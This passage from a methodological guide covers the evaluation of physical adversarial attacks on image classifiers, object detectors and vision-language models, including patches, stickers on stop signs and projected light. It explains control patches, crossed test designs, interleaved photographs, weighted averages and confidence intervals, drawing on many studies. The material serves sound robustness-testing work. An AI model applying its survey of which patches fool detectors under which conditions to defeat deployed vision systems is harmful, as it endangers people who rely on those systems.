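At 1 inch the covering had the opposite effect. Under the LED bulb, the detector never found the bare vase, but it found the vase behind white paper in all 500 frames and behind the best adversarial patch in 419. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that YOLOv2 has trouble with objects that fill much of the picture, and that something in front of the vase gives it enough context to recognise one. Comparing the patch with the bare vase is misleading here because it makes the patch appear to help the detector. The comparison with white paper suggests that the pattern made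 detection somewhat harder.

The best patch fairly consistently hid the vase better than paper did. The detector found the vase less often behind the patch than behind paper in 10 of the 20 conditions, equally often in 9 and more often in 1. The weakest patch did worse than paper overall, but less consistently. Nearly half of that difference comes from one scene, with the vase in the centre at 15 inches under the LED bulb, where the detector found the vase in every frame behind the patch and in none behind the paper.

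We can't tell from this why white paper did better than a printed pattern. The cause may have been the paper's brightness, since white reflects more light than ink, or a small difference in how the researchers positioned the two patches. A grey or shuffled control would have helped test the first explanation, and putting each patch up several times would have helped test the second. The 500 frames don't help, because they show the same still scene and so aren't independent tests.

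The failure count also depends on the label. YOLOv2 often labelled the vase a bottle, with or without a patch, and sometimes a cup. A frame in which it boxed the vase but labelled it "bottle" counts as a failure to find the vase, although the patch hadn't hidden anything. The detector sometimes labelled the patches themselves, most often as a cell phone or a remote.

### How much do coverings matter in other tests?

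The effect of a harmless covering varies so much between experiments that there is no standard allowance to subtract.

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a 35-centimetre board on which small hot bulbs formed the adversarial pattern. In each scene, actors walked the same path past an infrared camera three times, holding this board, a blank board or nothing, which gave a total of 1,853 frames for each condition. The adversarial board lowered the detector's average precision, a summary of missed people and false alarms, by 34.5%. The blank board lowered it by 14.9%, or 43% as much.

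That is a large effect for plain cardboard, but the cardboard hides body heat, which is what an infrared camera records. Blank cardboard doesn't control for the heat of the bulbs. Zhu and colleagues attached the bulbs with magnets so they could reposition them, and a board with the same bulbs in random positions would have been a closer control.

In the study of label-switch patches, which used remote-controlled toy cars and the YOLO detector, the printed adversarial patch succeeded 95.9% of the time and a printed patch of random pixels 3.7%. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers defined success. If a patch has to produce a particular wrong label, a random one will rarely succeed, even if it often makes the detector miss the car. A low success rate in such a test doesn't show that the random patch was harmless.

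*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) compares random patches with adversarial ones on three versions of the YOLOv5 detector. It reports success rates of 7% to 11% for random patches and 49% to 58% for adversarial ones, so covering alone accounts for less than a quarter of the effect on each version.

The result can also depend on which score the researchers use. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches into aerial pictures of cars, either on the roof, as strips around the car on three sides, or as strips on two sides. They measured the detector's mean average precision (average precision averaged over the classes).

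| Position | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch | Share of the drop that the random patch also caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Around three sides | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| On two sides | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns caused most of the drop, and their measure of the detector's confidence that an object was present supports this. The adversarial roof patch reduced that confidence by 73%, and the random one by only 29%. But the random roof patch accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop in the measure that reflects whether the detector found the cars. Both results can be true if a modest loss of confidence pushes many cars below the level at which the detector reports them.

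The strips lay beside the car instead of on it, and a random pattern still cut the detector's precision by about half. So even a patch that hides none of the object can have an effect that doesn't come from its computed design.

For their outdoor tests, Woo and Lee printed the roof patch on a sheet about 1.2 metres long. On a side street, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its level for the bare car. This comparison has no printed control, so we don't know how much of the fall a sheet of that size with a random pattern would have caused. Given the results on image files, it could be a large part.

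### Plain light as a control

A beam of light can wash out colours, cast shadows and make the camera adjust its settings, even though it doesn't hide an object as paper does. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, tested whether a computed light pattern had any effect that a plain lamp wouldn't.

In the first test, a projector cast a nearly black square with one coloured pixel onto a printed picture of a horse. A search program adjusted the pixel's position and colour to lower the classifier's score for "horse", which fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car, the score for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the most likely label. Neither test had a control for the extra light, and even the "black" part of the square added some because a projector can't project true black.

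They then ran a more careful test with ten toys, one for each of the classifier's labels, under four kinds of lighting: room light only, plain white light from the projector, white light with one randomly placed square, and white light with a square chosen by the search program. They didn't touch the toy between conditions. The table shows the average score for the correct label.

| Toy | Room light | Plain white light | Random square | Optimised square |
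|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Cat | 99.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Deer | 99.9% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Dog | 99.3% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Truck | 100% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

The other four toys (automobile, bird, horse and ship) kept a score of about 100% in every condition.

For the six toys in the table, the optimised light lowered the average score by 66 points and plain white light lowered it by 64. The optimised pattern was clearly more effective only on the dog, by about 13 points. Plain white light lowered the score slightly more for the cat and the frog. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute most of the drop to the adversarial pattern.

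These results don't show that optimised light is useless. The researchers took 20 photographs in each of the first three conditions but 200 for the optimised one, and those 200 cover the entire search, including its early, nearly random attempts. Their average therefore understates what the best pattern could do. Comparing the lowest scores would also be unfair, because the lowest of 200 scores will tend to be below the lowest of 20 by chance. A better test would be to project the pattern the search finally chose again and photograph it 20 more times.

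The attack was also very weak. It could change only one square in a 32-by-32 grid, and the square didn't have to fall on the toy. A projector that controls the whole grid might do much better than plain light, so the control has to match the attack being tested. The control should also use the same total amount of light, since a full white beam is brighter than most patterns and might cause more errors for that reason alone.

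The researchers' baseline probably exaggerated the harm from every kind of light. Before recording, they moved each toy until the classifier's score for the correct label was as high as possible, so most changes after that would lower the score. This affects the comparison with room light much more than the comparison between plain and optimised light.

### Counting only the images that survive a grey patch

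A tester who has control photographs can subtract the control's failure rate from the adversarial pattern's, as in the recalculated vase scores, or leave out the pictures where the control already causes a failure. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) do the latter in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. Their score is a conditional success rate like that of Eykholt and colleagues, but the reference is a grey patch instead of the clean object.

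The study tested six object detectors and five small vision-language models, which can locate a person in response to a written request. None of the eleven is a pure classifier. The patch was centered on the person, with sides half the person's width or height, whichever was smaller. The study used a separate patch for each model, computed with full access to that model.

A model counts as finding the person if its box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover together. A grey patch can therefore cause a failure without hiding the person, for example if the model draws a box around only the upper body. Liang and colleagues argue that this happens most to models that normally draw tight boxes, so a raw success rate would penalise them for being precise.

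One objection to subtraction is that it can underestimate the pattern's effect when the grey patch itself causes many failures. Suppose the grey patch makes a model miss 60 people out of 100, and the adversarial patch makes it miss the same 60 and 30 more. Subtraction gives 30 points. But the model still detected 40 people with the grey patch, and the pattern hid 30 of them, so the conditional rate is 75%. As with the clean object, the two scores measure different things.

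The table shows some of the results, for 331 test pictures similar to those used to compute the patches and for 999 pictures of pedestrians taken from cars.

| Model | Type | Conditional success rate, similar pictures | Conditional success rate, street pictures | People found in street pictures with no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector | 78.3% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| GDINO-Tiny | detector | 63.6% | 62.1% | 89.8% |
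| YOLO-World | detector | 18.2% | 25.3% | 75.2% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | vision-language | 55.2% | 15.4% | 86.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | vision-language | 14.3% | 5.8% | 87.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2% | 9.6% | 51.1% |

Across all eleven models, the rates range from 9.2% to 78.3% on the similar pictures and from 5.8% to 86.1% on the street pictures. The two families overlap a lot. The comparison with the grey patch already excludes failures that a plain covering causes, so most of these differences probably reflect how well each pattern worked on its model.

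These rates also depend partly on how the models were run. MiniCPM-V 4.6 has the lowest rate on the similar pictures, but its rate was 42.7% when the request for the same box was worded differently. For the detector GDINO-Base, raising the confidence threshold for reporting a person from 0.1 to 0.4 raised the rate from 3.6% to 77.4%.

A drawback of the conditional score is that it discards pictures. InternVL3-2B found the person behind the grey patch in 305 of the 999 street pictures, so its rate of 35.4% doesn't cover the other 694. MiniCPM-V 4.6 found the person in 366. Each model's rate is also based on a different set of pictures, so the rates don't rank the models fairly on the street pictures. The same problem arises with classifiers that have different clean error rates.

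InternVL3-2B found the person in 27.6% of the street pictures with no patch, or about 276. With a grey patch it found 305, so the grey patch must have helped in at least 29 pictures, much as white paper helped YOLOv2 find the nearby vase. If the model misses one of those people behind the adversarial patch, the score counts the miss as a success for the pattern, even though the model also misses that person with no patch. Liang and colleagues' statement that no failure in their results is attributable to poor baseline performance therefore isn't quite right for these pictures.

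Requiring the model to classify both the clean picture and the grey one correctly would fix this, but would mean discarding even more pictures. Publishing all three results for every picture would let readers apply either rule.

The researchers designed the patches in this study to be printable but tested them only digitally, by pasting them into image files. This makes the comparison with the grey patch unusually clean, because the two versions of each picture differ only in the patch and no sensor noise can change the classifier's output. With printed patches and a real camera, random failures could raise the score, so a tester would also need a second photograph of the grey patch as a negative control.

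## How is a controlled test across many conditions built?

In a single condition cell, a tester compares three versions of an object: clean, with a control patch and with the adversarial pattern. A test across many conditions repeats this comparison in every cell. That can take hundreds of photographs over several days, during which the light, the camera or the position of the object may change.

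Researchers haven't agreed on a test procedure. Wang and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on physical attacks and listed a uniform test criterion among the unsolved problems. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and defines terms, but it isn't a test protocol. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), Bagley, Meakin and colleagues still described physical testing as often unsystematic, with many papers presenting isolated successes.

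Four recent studies illustrate current practice. Bagley and colleagues showed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. Biton, Shams and colleagues projected patterns onto a 33-centimetre model car (*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, 2025). Zheng, Sun and colleagues filmed people with patches to compare defences (*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, 2025). Yan, Hu and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square (*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, 2026).

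| Study | Distances | Angles | Light | Amount of data | Baseline in the same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | 2 to 9 m | up to 45° sideways and 20° up or down | one fixed set-up | video of six cardboard figures | blank screen and random noise |
| Biton and colleagues | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | −20°, 0° and 20° | 100, 200 and 400 lux | 81 runs | the car with no projection |
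| Zheng and colleagues | 3, 6 and 9 m | −90° to 90° | five numbered levels | 540 frames of 30 patches | none reported |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | −30°, 0° and 30° | not varied | 20 trials in each of 9 cells | described in words only |

All four tested object detectors, but a classifier test has to solve the same design problems.

### Choosing factors and levels

A factor is something the tester changes on purpose, such as distance. Its levels are the values it takes, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 feet. Each step up in this series halves the object's width in the image. With levels of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, two-thirds of the total shrinkage would happen in the first step, leaving little for the last two. Light levels should also be multiplied at each step, because a camera's exposure settings work in doublings.

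The range of each condition matters more than the number of levels tested within it. Biton and colleagues conclude that their attack is robust to varying light, but they varied it only from 100 to 400 lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. An office typically has 300 to 500 lux and an overcast day several thousand, so their result covers dim to ordinary indoor light and doesn't show whether the attack would work on a road sign in daylight. Yan and colleagues describe 0.5 to 1.5 metres as covering near to far range for surveillance, although many security cameras are several metres from the people they film.

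A short pilot with the clean object shows where the useful range ends. In the projector study, the detector didn't find the car beyond 1.5 metres, with or without a pattern on it. A tester who planned to test at 1, 2 and 4 metres would have learned almost nothing from two-thirds of the runs. Conditions where the detector always misses the clean object still belong in the report, because they show where the camera is useless even without a perturbation, but they need only a few photographs.

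Testing a sticker on a stop sign at three light levels, four distances and three angles requires 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. With three versions of the sign and five photographs of each version per combination, the test takes 540 photographs. Zheng and colleagues also took 540 frames, for 30 patches.

### What to hold fixed, and how to measure the light

Anything that isn't a factor should stay the same, including the camera, background, cropping method and model version. Tape on the floor fixes the positions of the tripod and the object. A cardboard template with a hole puts the sticker and the control patch in the same place each time.

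Automatic exposure may darken the whole picture in response to a bright patch, but a single manual setting for all 36 cells would leave some photographs nearly black. A reasonable compromise is to let the camera choose its settings once in each cell, with the clean object in view, and then lock exposure, white balance and focus for all three versions. The settings then suit the light in each cell, and the versions differ only in the covering. If the real system uses automatic exposure, any change the patch causes in the camera's settings is part of the attack's effect, and a second set of photographs with nothing locked can measure it.

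The light meter belongs flat against the object's surface, facing outwards, because indoor light at the camera can differ a lot from light at the object. A small lamp 1 metre from a sign puts about four times as much light on it as the same lamp at 2 metres. Biton and colleagues measured their light levels with a meter and reported them in lux, so another laboratory can approximately recreate them. Zheng and colleagues numbered their levels from 1 to 5, so other laboratories can't tell how bright each one was.

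Lux measures how much light reaches a surface, but not the light's colour or direction. A yellowish lamp to one side and a white panel overhead can both give 200 lux but produce quite different photographs. The notes should therefore also include the type and position of every lamp.

Changing the viewpoint can unintentionally change the lighting. If the tester turns a sign 60 degrees away from a lamp that was facing it, the light on its surface drops by half, so the tester can't separate the effect of the angle from the effect of dimmer light. *AngleRoCL* (2025), a study of patches meant to work from many viewpoints, avoids this by fixing an A4 print in place and moving the camera around it at a constant distance. The light falling on the patch stays the same, although the background and any glare still change.

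### Why the conditions should be crossed

Crossing two factors means testing every level of one with every level of the other. Many tests instead start from one standard set-up and change a single factor at a time. For the stop sign, this would take 8 cells instead of 36, but it couldn't detect interactions between the factors.

The table gives the success rates that *AdvScene* reports for patches in real photographs, grouped by distance and angle.

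| Distance | 0–15° | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no data |

In a baseline frontal view from 1 to 3 metres, the patches succeed 60.7% of the time. Moving the camera to a steep angle raises this to 66.9%, and moving it closer while keeping the frontal view raises it to 62.6%. Doing both cuts the measured rate to 0.2%, although adding the two separate increases would predict about 69%.

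The attack succeeded most often at steep angles from 1 to 3 metres away. A tester who started from under a metre, where steep angles seem to defeat the attack, would make the opposite mistake and expect it to fail at steep angles from 1 to 3 metres too.

Each group can mix several scenes, so differences between the scenes might explain part of the gap between 0.2% and 66.9%. Testing one patch on one object at every combination of angle and distance, with the same lamps throughout, would show whether angle and distance were responsible.

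Changing two factors at once without crossing them is worse still. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a test in which a patch printed for a bottle was photographed in four conditions: from the front at 40 centimetres, from 10 degrees at 50 centimetres, and from the front on two other bottles at 54 centimetres. The YOLOv5 detector called the first bottle a chair in the frontal view, with a confidence of 0.59, and a TV monitor in the angled view, with 0.35. It still called the other two bottles "bottle", but put the box in the wrong place. We can't tell whether the label changed between the first two views because of the distance or the angle. The weaker effect on the other two bottles could likewise be due to their distance or their shape. The paper calls this a pilot, and it was enough to check whether the patch has any effect.

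Crossing also uses photographs efficiently because each one helps measure all three factors, whereas most photographs in a one-at-a-time test help measure only one. In the 540-photograph design, each light level appears in 12 cells, and so in 180 photographs, and each distance appears in 135 photographs.

When there are too many factors to test every combination, a *fractional* design tests a balanced part of the grid. Six factors with two levels each give 64 cells, and a suitable half of them still allows the tester to estimate each factor's effect and each interaction between two factors. This assumes that interactions among four or more factors are negligible. Because half of the cells remain untested, the design is better for finding out which factors matter than for finding the conditions in which an attack works best.

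### How far the recent studies crossed their factors

In the projector study, Biton and colleagues tested every combination of three projectors, three light levels, three distances and three angles, with one run for each of the 81 combinations. For each run, they published the percentage by which the pattern lowered the detector's confidence in the car.

They could have made more use of the crossed factors in their summary, but they ran a separate analysis of variance on each factor. This method tests whether the average result differs between the levels of a factor.

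| Factor | Median drop in confidence at each level | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.65% at 0.5 m, 15.9% at 1 m, 76.5% at 1.5 m | about 0.000000000000002 |
| Projector (1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 lumens) | 6.7%, 9.2%, 29.6% | 0.09 |
| Angle | 10.5% at −20°, 45.5% at 0°, 6.3% at 20° | 0.11 |
| Room light | 12.7% at 100 lux, 10.6% at 200 lux, 8.9% at 400 lux | 0.33 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. Distance clearly matters. The test didn't detect an effect of room light (p = 0.33), but that doesn't show there is none. A third of the runs were at half a metre, where the pattern hardly worked in any light, so room light could make little difference there. Room light could have a large effect at 1.5 metres and still look unimportant when the results are averaged across distances.

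Biton and colleagues did not test the most likely interaction, which is between room light and projector brightness. Room light washes out a projected pattern, so it should affect a weak projector more than a strong one. They could have tested this even with one run per cell. The 81 results allow 80 independent comparisons, of which 8 describe the four factors and 24 describe the interactions between pairs of factors. The other 48 can be used to estimate random variation, assuming that more complicated interactions are small. The three projectors are also different models from different makers, so comparing them isn't purely a test of light output.

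Biton and colleagues also appear to have computed a new pattern for every run. If so, the grid shows where an attacker with a projector and a camera at the scene could find a pattern that works, but not how well one fixed pattern works as conditions change, which is what someone testing a sticker wants to know.

Yan and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three distances and three angles, with 20 trials for each, so one trial changes a combination's result by 5 percentage points. They report stronger effects at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre, and at 0 degrees than at 30. Lighting was not one of the variables they tested.

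The test of defences can't have covered every combination of light, distance and angle for each patch, because its 540 frames come to only 18 per patch. Five light levels and three distances take 15 frames at a single angle, which leaves three frames for all the other angles between −90 and 90 degrees. Zheng and colleagues don't say which patches they filmed under which conditions, and the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* doesn't list this either. If they filmed different patches under different conditions, and the stronger patches happened to be filmed in dim light, the difference between patches would look like an effect of the lighting.

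Bagley and colleagues report their results for distance, sideways angle and vertical angle in separate graphs, so a reader can't see how a patch did under a combination of conditions, such as 45 degrees from 9 metres.

### The order of the photographs

Suppose the tester photographs the clean sign in all 36 cells in the morning and the stickered sign in the afternoon. By then the sun has moved, the camera has warmed up, and someone has bumped the tripod. All of these changes coincide with the switch from the clean sign to the stickered one, so no later analysis can separate their effects from the effect of the stickers.

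Conditions drift even in a laboratory, so repeated photographs of the same scene are not identical measurements. Biton and colleagues took four pictures of an unchanging scene with each of three cameras, 30 seconds apart. On average, 78% of the pixels changed from one picture to the next, and the largest change in any single pixel averaged 75 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most of these changes are probably small and harmless, and the figures don't measure how often a detector's output would have changed.

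The remedy is to interleave the versions within each cell, for example by taking six photographs in the order clean, adversarial, control, control, adversarial, clean. If the light fades by 10 lux between photographs, all three versions get the same average light, because each version's two photographs are equally far from the middle of the sequence. In the order clean, clean, control, control, adversarial, adversarial, the adversarial version would get 40 lux less than the clean one on average. In the first order, the final clean photograph also serves as a negative control, because it is taken after all the handling.

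A symmetrical order cancels only steady drift, so a cloud that passes during the second and fifth photographs would still affect just one version. Testers also randomise, for example by drawing lots in each cell to assign versions to places in the sequence. This keeps such disturbances from affecting the same version every time, although conditions may still be unequal between versions in any one cell.

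Complete randomisation would mean moving the lamps hundreds of times. It is easier to work in blocks, which are groups of photographs that share a set-up. The tester sets one light level, visits the 12 combinations of distance and angle in random order, photographs all three versions of the sign at each, and then changes the lamps. Clean and stickered signs are compared within each block, so differences between blocks have little effect on that comparison. They can distort the comparison between light levels much more. If the tester sets up each level only once, anything unusual about that session will look like an effect of light, so it is worth repeating every level on a second day, in a different order.

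Between repeats in the same cell, the tester should also take the sticker off, put it back and aim the camera again, so that the repeats include errors from those steps.

### What goes wrong without clean and control versions

In the test of defences, the detector's average precision on people with patches rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew. Zheng and colleagues conclude that patches weaken with distance. They report no results for clean frames, but the conclusion is plausible because distance normally makes people harder to detect. Their finding that detection was worst between −30 and 30 degrees, where the patch faces the camera, is also plausible without clean frames.

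Their result for light is harder to interpret. Detection improved as the light got brighter, and they take this as a sign that the attack weakened. But brighter light would probably also help the detector find people without patches, and only clean frames could show how much of the improvement came from that.

Clean frames from the physical test would also have shown whether PAD, a defence that looks for patches and blanks them out, also blanks out people who aren't wearing patches. PAD was among the best defences on image files but fell behind many others in front of a real camera, because it often mistook people for patches. On clean image files, it lowered the detectors' average precision only slightly, from 92.7% to 91.4%, according to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

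Yan and colleagues write that the detector accurately found people without the patch, but they don't give a detection rate for each combination of conditions. At half a metre, a person is too large to fit in the picture, and the vase experiment showed that a detector can miss a clean object at very close range. Some of the patch's apparent successes at that distance might therefore be misses that would have happened without it.

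The projector study has a clean baseline in every cell but no plain-light control. This matters because Nichols and Jasper found that plain white light accounted for almost all of the harm done by their projected pattern. Some of Biton and colleagues' results would fit the same explanation. The brightest projector was the most effective. In a separate test with six ceramic cups, the pattern lowered the detector's confidence by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups but only by 45% on a blue one. A pale cup shows a pattern more clearly, as they suggest, but it also reflects more light of any kind. However, they report that confidence normally starts high and falls while the program adjusts the pattern, which suggests that the pattern does contribute. Projecting a plain white square of the same size and brightness would have shown how much the pattern contributed.

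### Putting the patch on a screen

Much of the work in a physical test is replacing one print with another in exactly the same place. Bagley and colleagues avoided this by mounting a screen in front of a cardboard cut-out of a celebrity. They could switch between the patch, random noise and a blank screen without touching the setup, so all three appeared at the same position, size and angle. The cut-out also stayed still, unlike a live person. They ran the YOLOv2 detector on frames of the resulting video and averaged the highest detection score from each frame.

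When the researchers repeated the test with real people, each scene only approximately matched the one it was meant to copy, and they warn against comparing the scores directly. On a screen, however, a computer can show ten patterns in random order, dozens of times, in a few minutes. It can also show the same pattern twice at different times, which gives a quick estimate of how much the scores vary when the pattern stays the same.

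Detection scores with a blank screen or random noise tended to fall as the camera moved away from the cut-out, and the patches' effect tended to shrink. Both trends had exceptions, and the scores jumped sharply for some combinations of figure and distance. Bagley and colleagues suggest that imaging losses and ambient lighting may explain the jumps. Another possibility is a quirk of the set-up at that distance, such as a reflection on the screen. Moving the camera away and back would test this, because a jump caused by such a quirk would probably not recur, while one caused by distance would. The researchers expected the patches to work best from straight ahead and steadily worse towards the sides. This was roughly true, though some patches still worked at extreme angles.

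The blank-screen baseline is closer to a black control patch than to a clean object, so the test doesn't measure how much the screen lowers detection by covering part of the figure.

The main drawback of using a screen is lost realism, because a screen emits light while paper reflects it. White paper that reflects 80% of the light has a brightness of about 25 candelas per square metre at 100 lux, 100 at 400 lux and 2,500 on an overcast day with 10,000 lux. A screen set to 250 stays at about 250 in all three, so it is ten times as bright as the paper in the dimmest case and a tenth as bright outdoors. Adding a screen to a test that varies the light would therefore create an interaction between light and patch that doesn't occur with stickers. Bagley and colleagues kept the light fixed, so their comparison between patches avoids this problem, but their results don't show how the patches would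 perform at dusk.

Testing on a screen also leaves out printing, and a patch that does well on a screen may lose much of its effect on paper. Biton and colleagues compared pasted and printed patches using two detectors and five objects. The average confidence was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with a patch pasted into the image file, and 0.90 with the same patch printed by an industrial machine and stuck on. Some screens also change colour when seen from the side. A flat cut-out of a person seen from 45 degrees looks like a squeezed front view, whereas a real person would show a shoulder and the side of the head.

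A screen works well for ranking many patches quickly. Testing prints of the best few under the same combinations of conditions would show whether the ranking holds.

### What the average depends on

After a test with 36 cells, most people want one number. Any average depends on which cells the tester included and how much weight each one gets:

weighted average = Σ (weight of the cell × result in the cell), where the weights add up to 1

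*AdvScene* reports an overall success rate of 45.3% for the photographs in the grid above. That figure averages over observations, so groups with more photographs count for more. Giving each of the eight groups equal weight produces 39.3%. Neither number describes any particular use, because the same photographs give different rates when weighted by how often each condition occurs. If a camera at an entrance sees 80% of objects from 1 to 3 metres and the rest from closer up, with all angles equally common, the weighted success rate would be 53%. For a camera that sees 90% of objects from beyond 3 metres and 10% from 1 to 3 metres, it would be 26%.

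The same problem affects Eykholt and colleagues' classifier results for the stop sign. Their 66.67% success rate for the graffiti stickers gives every position equal weight. If the positions at 5 feet, where the stickers mostly failed, received only a tenth of the total weight, the rate would be 83%. The lower weight is arguably more realistic, because a driver approaching at a steady speed spends very little time within 5 feet of a sign.

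The weights should come from how people will use the system, for example from a log of the distances and light levels a camera operates at over a month. They should be set before the tester sees the results, because otherwise it is too easy to choose weights that support a preferred conclusion. Weighting conditions by how much time the system spends in them isn't always right. A car has to recognise a stop sign while it can still brake, so errors after that point matter less, however many frames they affect.

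An average can hide a cell in which the attack nearly always works, and an attacker who can choose the conditions will choose that one. The worst cell is therefore worth reporting separately, but the worst of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose that the true failure rate is 20% in all 36 cells, with five photographs of the stickered sign in each. The chance of three or more failures in a given cell is about 6%, so on average about two cells will show a failure rate of 60% or higher by chance alone. Taking new photographs in the apparent worst cell, and reporting only those for it, removes this bias.

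The full table shows where the attack fails as well as where it works, but failures often go unreported. Bagley and colleagues also tested their patches in front of the camera on other detectors, but say only that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Those numbers would have helped anyone deciding whether a patch made for one detector threatens another.

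## How many photographs are enough, and which of them are independent?

A sticker that works 85% of the time has about a 9% chance of succeeding in all 15 photographs of a small test. A success rate therefore needs a confidence interval, which is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If a tester repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

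### What 15 photographs can establish

Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered stop sign once from each of 15 positions. The table shows three kinds of 95% interval for the share of photographs in which the classifier output the target label. All three are calculated by treating the positions as independent trials.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
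| 15 of 15 (art stickers, LISA-CNN) | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 78% to 100% |
| 12 of 15 (art stickers, GTSRB-CNN) | 60% to 100.2% | 55% to 93% | 52% to 96% |
| 10 of 15 (graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN) | 43% to 91% | 42% to 85% | 38% to 88% |

The usual formula is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of trials)

The interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) has zero width for a perfect score and can extend past 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 yes-or-no results, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. The exact 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary.

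All three intervals assume that the 15 positions are a random sample, but the researchers chose them. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance on evaluating language models, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to condition cells. A tester needs repeated photographs at each of these 15 positions to find out how reliably the stickers work there, but needs more positions to find out how they work across the whole range from which a driver might see the sign, preferably drawn at random from that range.

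The 15 photographs of each altered sign also share one sign, one set of stickers and one camera. If the printer reproduced the colours unusually well, that would have helped the attack in all 15. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated printing errors by adding random colour changes to patches. Changes of up to 20% cut one dark patch's success rate from 74.2% to 27.3%, but a full-brightness patch's rate fell only from 89.4% to 83.3%. The effect of using a second print could therefore be large or small, and a test with only one print can't measure it.

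### Five hundred frames of one scene

Taking more frames of the same scene adds little information if the frames all look alike. Let r be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene. It is 0 if frames from one scene agree no more often than frames from different scenes, and 1 if frames from the same scene always give the same result. For m frames per scene:

effective number of frames = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

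This is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average.

| Correlation r | 5 frames | 50 frames | 500 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 34 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent frames can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between frames, however many the camera records. At a correlation of 0.9, 500 frames are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, which is barely more than you would get from five frames.

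Correlations this high do occur. In the vase experiment, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero ran the object detector separately on each of a scene's 500 frames. In 53 of the 80 scenes with a patch or white paper, the detector found the vase in every frame or in none. The published counts for white paper give a correlation of about 0.89, so its 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Part of this correlation comes from the deliberate differences in light, distance and placement between scenes. The researchers would have had to rebuild the *same* scene several times to find out how much frames vary between rebuilds.

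In the ten scenes with the vase in the centre, the best patch had an average attack gain of 58 percentage points. If all the frames were independent, the 95% margin would be about 1.6 points either way. Treating each scene as one measurement widens the margin to about 43 points. The resulting interval still excludes zero, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Other tests have the same gap between the number of images and the number of independent units:

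- *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset for testing detectors, has 1,011 photographs of patches, but only 20 people took them. If photographs by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the dataset would be worth about 170 independent photographs.
- *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) filmed cars at 25 frames a second. A minute of video at that rate contains 1,500 frames, but the researchers put patches on only three cars.
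- *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* repeated its detector test with six cardboard figures, which gives some idea of how much results vary between people. It displayed the patches on a screen, so it can't show how much they vary between prints.

The conclusion a tester wants to draw determines what to repeat. Pictures taken 30 seconds apart, like those by Biton and colleagues, mainly capture camera noise. Rebuilding the scene also captures small errors in position and light. A new print captures printing errors, and a new object shows whether the result was peculiar to one sign. Remaking a patch can change its size as well as its colours. *Area is all you need* (2023) remade published clothing patches from screenshots of the original papers, and one copy appeared to be smaller than the original. The researchers report that errors in size or orientation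 had a measurable but not crippling effect on success.

### McNemar's test for matched pairs

McNemar's test is a simple way to check whether a perturbation changes the error rate in matched pairs of photographs. It compares the number of broken pairs, where the classifier gets only the perturbed photograph wrong, with the number of rescued pairs, where it gets only the clean one wrong. If the perturbation had no effect, the two kinds should be about equally common. The test ignores pairs where the classifier gets both photographs right or both wrong, because they show no difference between the clean and perturbed versions.

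The earlier example of 200 pairs had 55 broken and 10 rescued:

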